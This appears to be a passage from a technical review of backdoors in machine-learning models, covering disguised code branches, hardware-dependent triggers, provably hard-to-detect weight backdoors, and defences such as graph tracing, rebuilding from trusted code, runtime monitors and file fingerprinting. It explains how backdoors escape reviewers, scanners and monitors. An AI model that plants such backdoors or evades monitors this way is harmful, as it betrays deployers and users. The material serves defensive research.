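A person who reviews the code briefly is unlikely to find a well-disguised branch. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two vision-language models. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each backdoored file. When asked which version they preferred, 8 practitioners chose the backdoored one for the first model and 10 for the second, and none raised a security concern.

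The researchers then warned the participants that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in the first model, and nobody found the one in the second. The group was small and had little time, so a professional audit might do better. But the participants already had the right files, whereas an auditor would have to find them in a whole repository.

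Clean source code doesn't guarantee a clean model either, because a compiler or export tool can add malicious logic after training. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys such attacks and reports that a commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Childress and colleagues treat these branches as suspected rather than confirmed backdoors because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

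### Backdoors that need particular hardware

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it. In the simplest version, one first-layer unit reacts strongly to a small patch of ordinary pixels. That reaction is harmless on its own, but a tampered chip detects it and changes the model's answer.

The attack succeeded nearly every time on the tampered chip, but on an untampered chip at most 0.6% of triggered pictures received the attacker's label. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on three sets of small pictures and 2.6 points on ImageNet. Pruning the fourth channel would leave this unit in place, because its weights apply to colours that every photograph uses. If the model file were tested on a trusted computer, it would give correct answers even with the trigger present.

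The attack applies to custom chips for devices such as cameras and cars. Amgain and colleagues exclude ordinary graphics cards and processors from its scope, so a deployer who runs the model on that hardware avoids this particular threat. They call the chip's extra circuitry practically impossible to detect, but they base this on its estimated size and power use, not hardware tests.

### What the undetectability results prove

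A supplier can also hide the backdoor in the weights without changing the architecture or the hardware. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be undetectable in certain very simple networks with random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the idea to trained image classifiers.

Its proof rests on a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection. Someone receives a set of random vectors with d entries each and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

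$$\mathcal{N}(0,\, I_d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{N}(0,\, I_d + \theta\, s s^{\top})$$

The first is pure noise. The second is the same noise with some extra variance, θ, along a hidden direction s that involves only a few of the d entries (for example, it might involve 22 of 512). Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem reliably when θ is small enough, though nobody has proved it.

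The theorem shows that telling the backdoored model from a clean reference model is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection. Anyone with an efficient detector could solve sparse PCA detection by adding the vectors being tested to a network's weights and running the detector. This holds even if the detector has access to every weight and is designed with general knowledge of how the attack works.

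The most debatable assumption is the choice of reference model, which is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. The proof requires the original to score its chosen class clearly above the others on nearly all pictures, so that the noise rarely changes which class is chosen. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training doesn't produce models with this added noise. A detector that can't distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy one might still distinguish it from ordinarily trained models.

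The theorem also describes only what happens as the layers grow very wide, so it doesn't rule out detecting a backdoor in a network of finite width. On CIFAR-10, the reference version of ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 86.8% and the backdoored version 78.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a deployer who knew what accuracy to expect would often notice the difference. The backdoor in the vision transformer was much harder to detect this way, because accuracy was 97.5% for the reference version and 97.3% for the backdoored one. Three published detectors did little better than guessing overall, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

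Eggen and colleagues built a different backdoor for ResNet-18 and vision transformers, which they conjecture, but do not prove, is undetectable. It strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. Across 16 combinations of model, dataset and class pair, the backdoored models classified 85% to 100% of triggered pictures as the target class, and the detector *Neural Cleanse* flagged none of the backdoors.

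Some of that success doesn't depend on the backdoor. For one pair of tissue types, the trigger worked on the clean transformer 96% of the time. For a pair of blood cell types, it never worked on the clean transformer but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one.

In both studies, the trigger lies in ordinary pixels and the attack changes only layers near the output. The first layer is the same as in a clean model, so inspecting it can't reveal which pixels carry the trigger, and there is no separate slice to prune. It is therefore risky for a deployer to conclude from inspecting the weights that the known pathway is the only one. The guarantee for internal padding still holds, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

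### Checking every route through the model

A deployer can check for side branches by tracing where the input goes in the computation graph. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this tracing for a different purpose. Services often process several users' requests together in a batch, and a backdoored architecture can let one user read or change another user's answer. The tool is used to prove that a given graph doesn't allow this.

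The tool gives each user in the batch a number. It labels every value in the graph with the lowest and highest numbers of the users who might have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3). If an operation mixes it with a value from user 5, the result has the label (3, 5), and the tool reports a possible leak.

The same method could test the assumption behind first-layer pruning, although nobody appears to have done this. The deployer would label the input rather than the users, remove the label from the first layer's output, and check whether the label still reaches the model's answer. If it does, some part of the input goes round the first layer. An ordinary ResNet would pass, because its shortcut connections start after that layer. Some models would fail because they have a harmless second route, such as the mask in *LAS-CLIP*, so a failure doesn't prove malice.

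Passing this test would not rule out a trigger that enters through the first layer's colour weights, or a branch that takes the model's output as its input. Küchler and colleagues ran the tool on 1,680 model files and proved 361 free of leaks between users. They found leaks in 269, caused by an operation that rescales numbers using the whole batch, and got neither result for the rest. The analysis needs a rule for every operation in the graph, and each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a service that accepts several sizes has to check them all.

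A more direct remedy is to rebuild the model. The deployer loads only the supplier's weights into architecture code from a trusted library, which leaves out any extra branch in the supplier's code. The loading software should reject a file with entries that the trusted code doesn't expect, because a backdoor may store part of its logic in them. Rebuilding doesn't remove a backdoor in the ordinary weights, and only retraining from scratch on trusted data would reliably do that.

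Briglia and colleagues also tested a monitor that looks for unusual changes between layers while the model runs. On one model, it flagged all 500 triggered requests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. On the other, it flagged 92.4% of triggered requests and 9.9% of clean ones. The backdoors tested used triggers in the text and acted at a single layer. The researchers expect an attacker could evade the monitor by spreading the change over several layers.

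After these checks, the deployer should record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file and have the service check the file against it before loading the model. This detects later substitutions, including a return to the unpruned original, but not a backdoor that the audit missed. The audit should therefore cover the exported graph that the service loads, not just the source code. If a compiler then turns that graph into machine code, the deployer still has to trust the compiler, as Küchler and colleagues do in their proofs.
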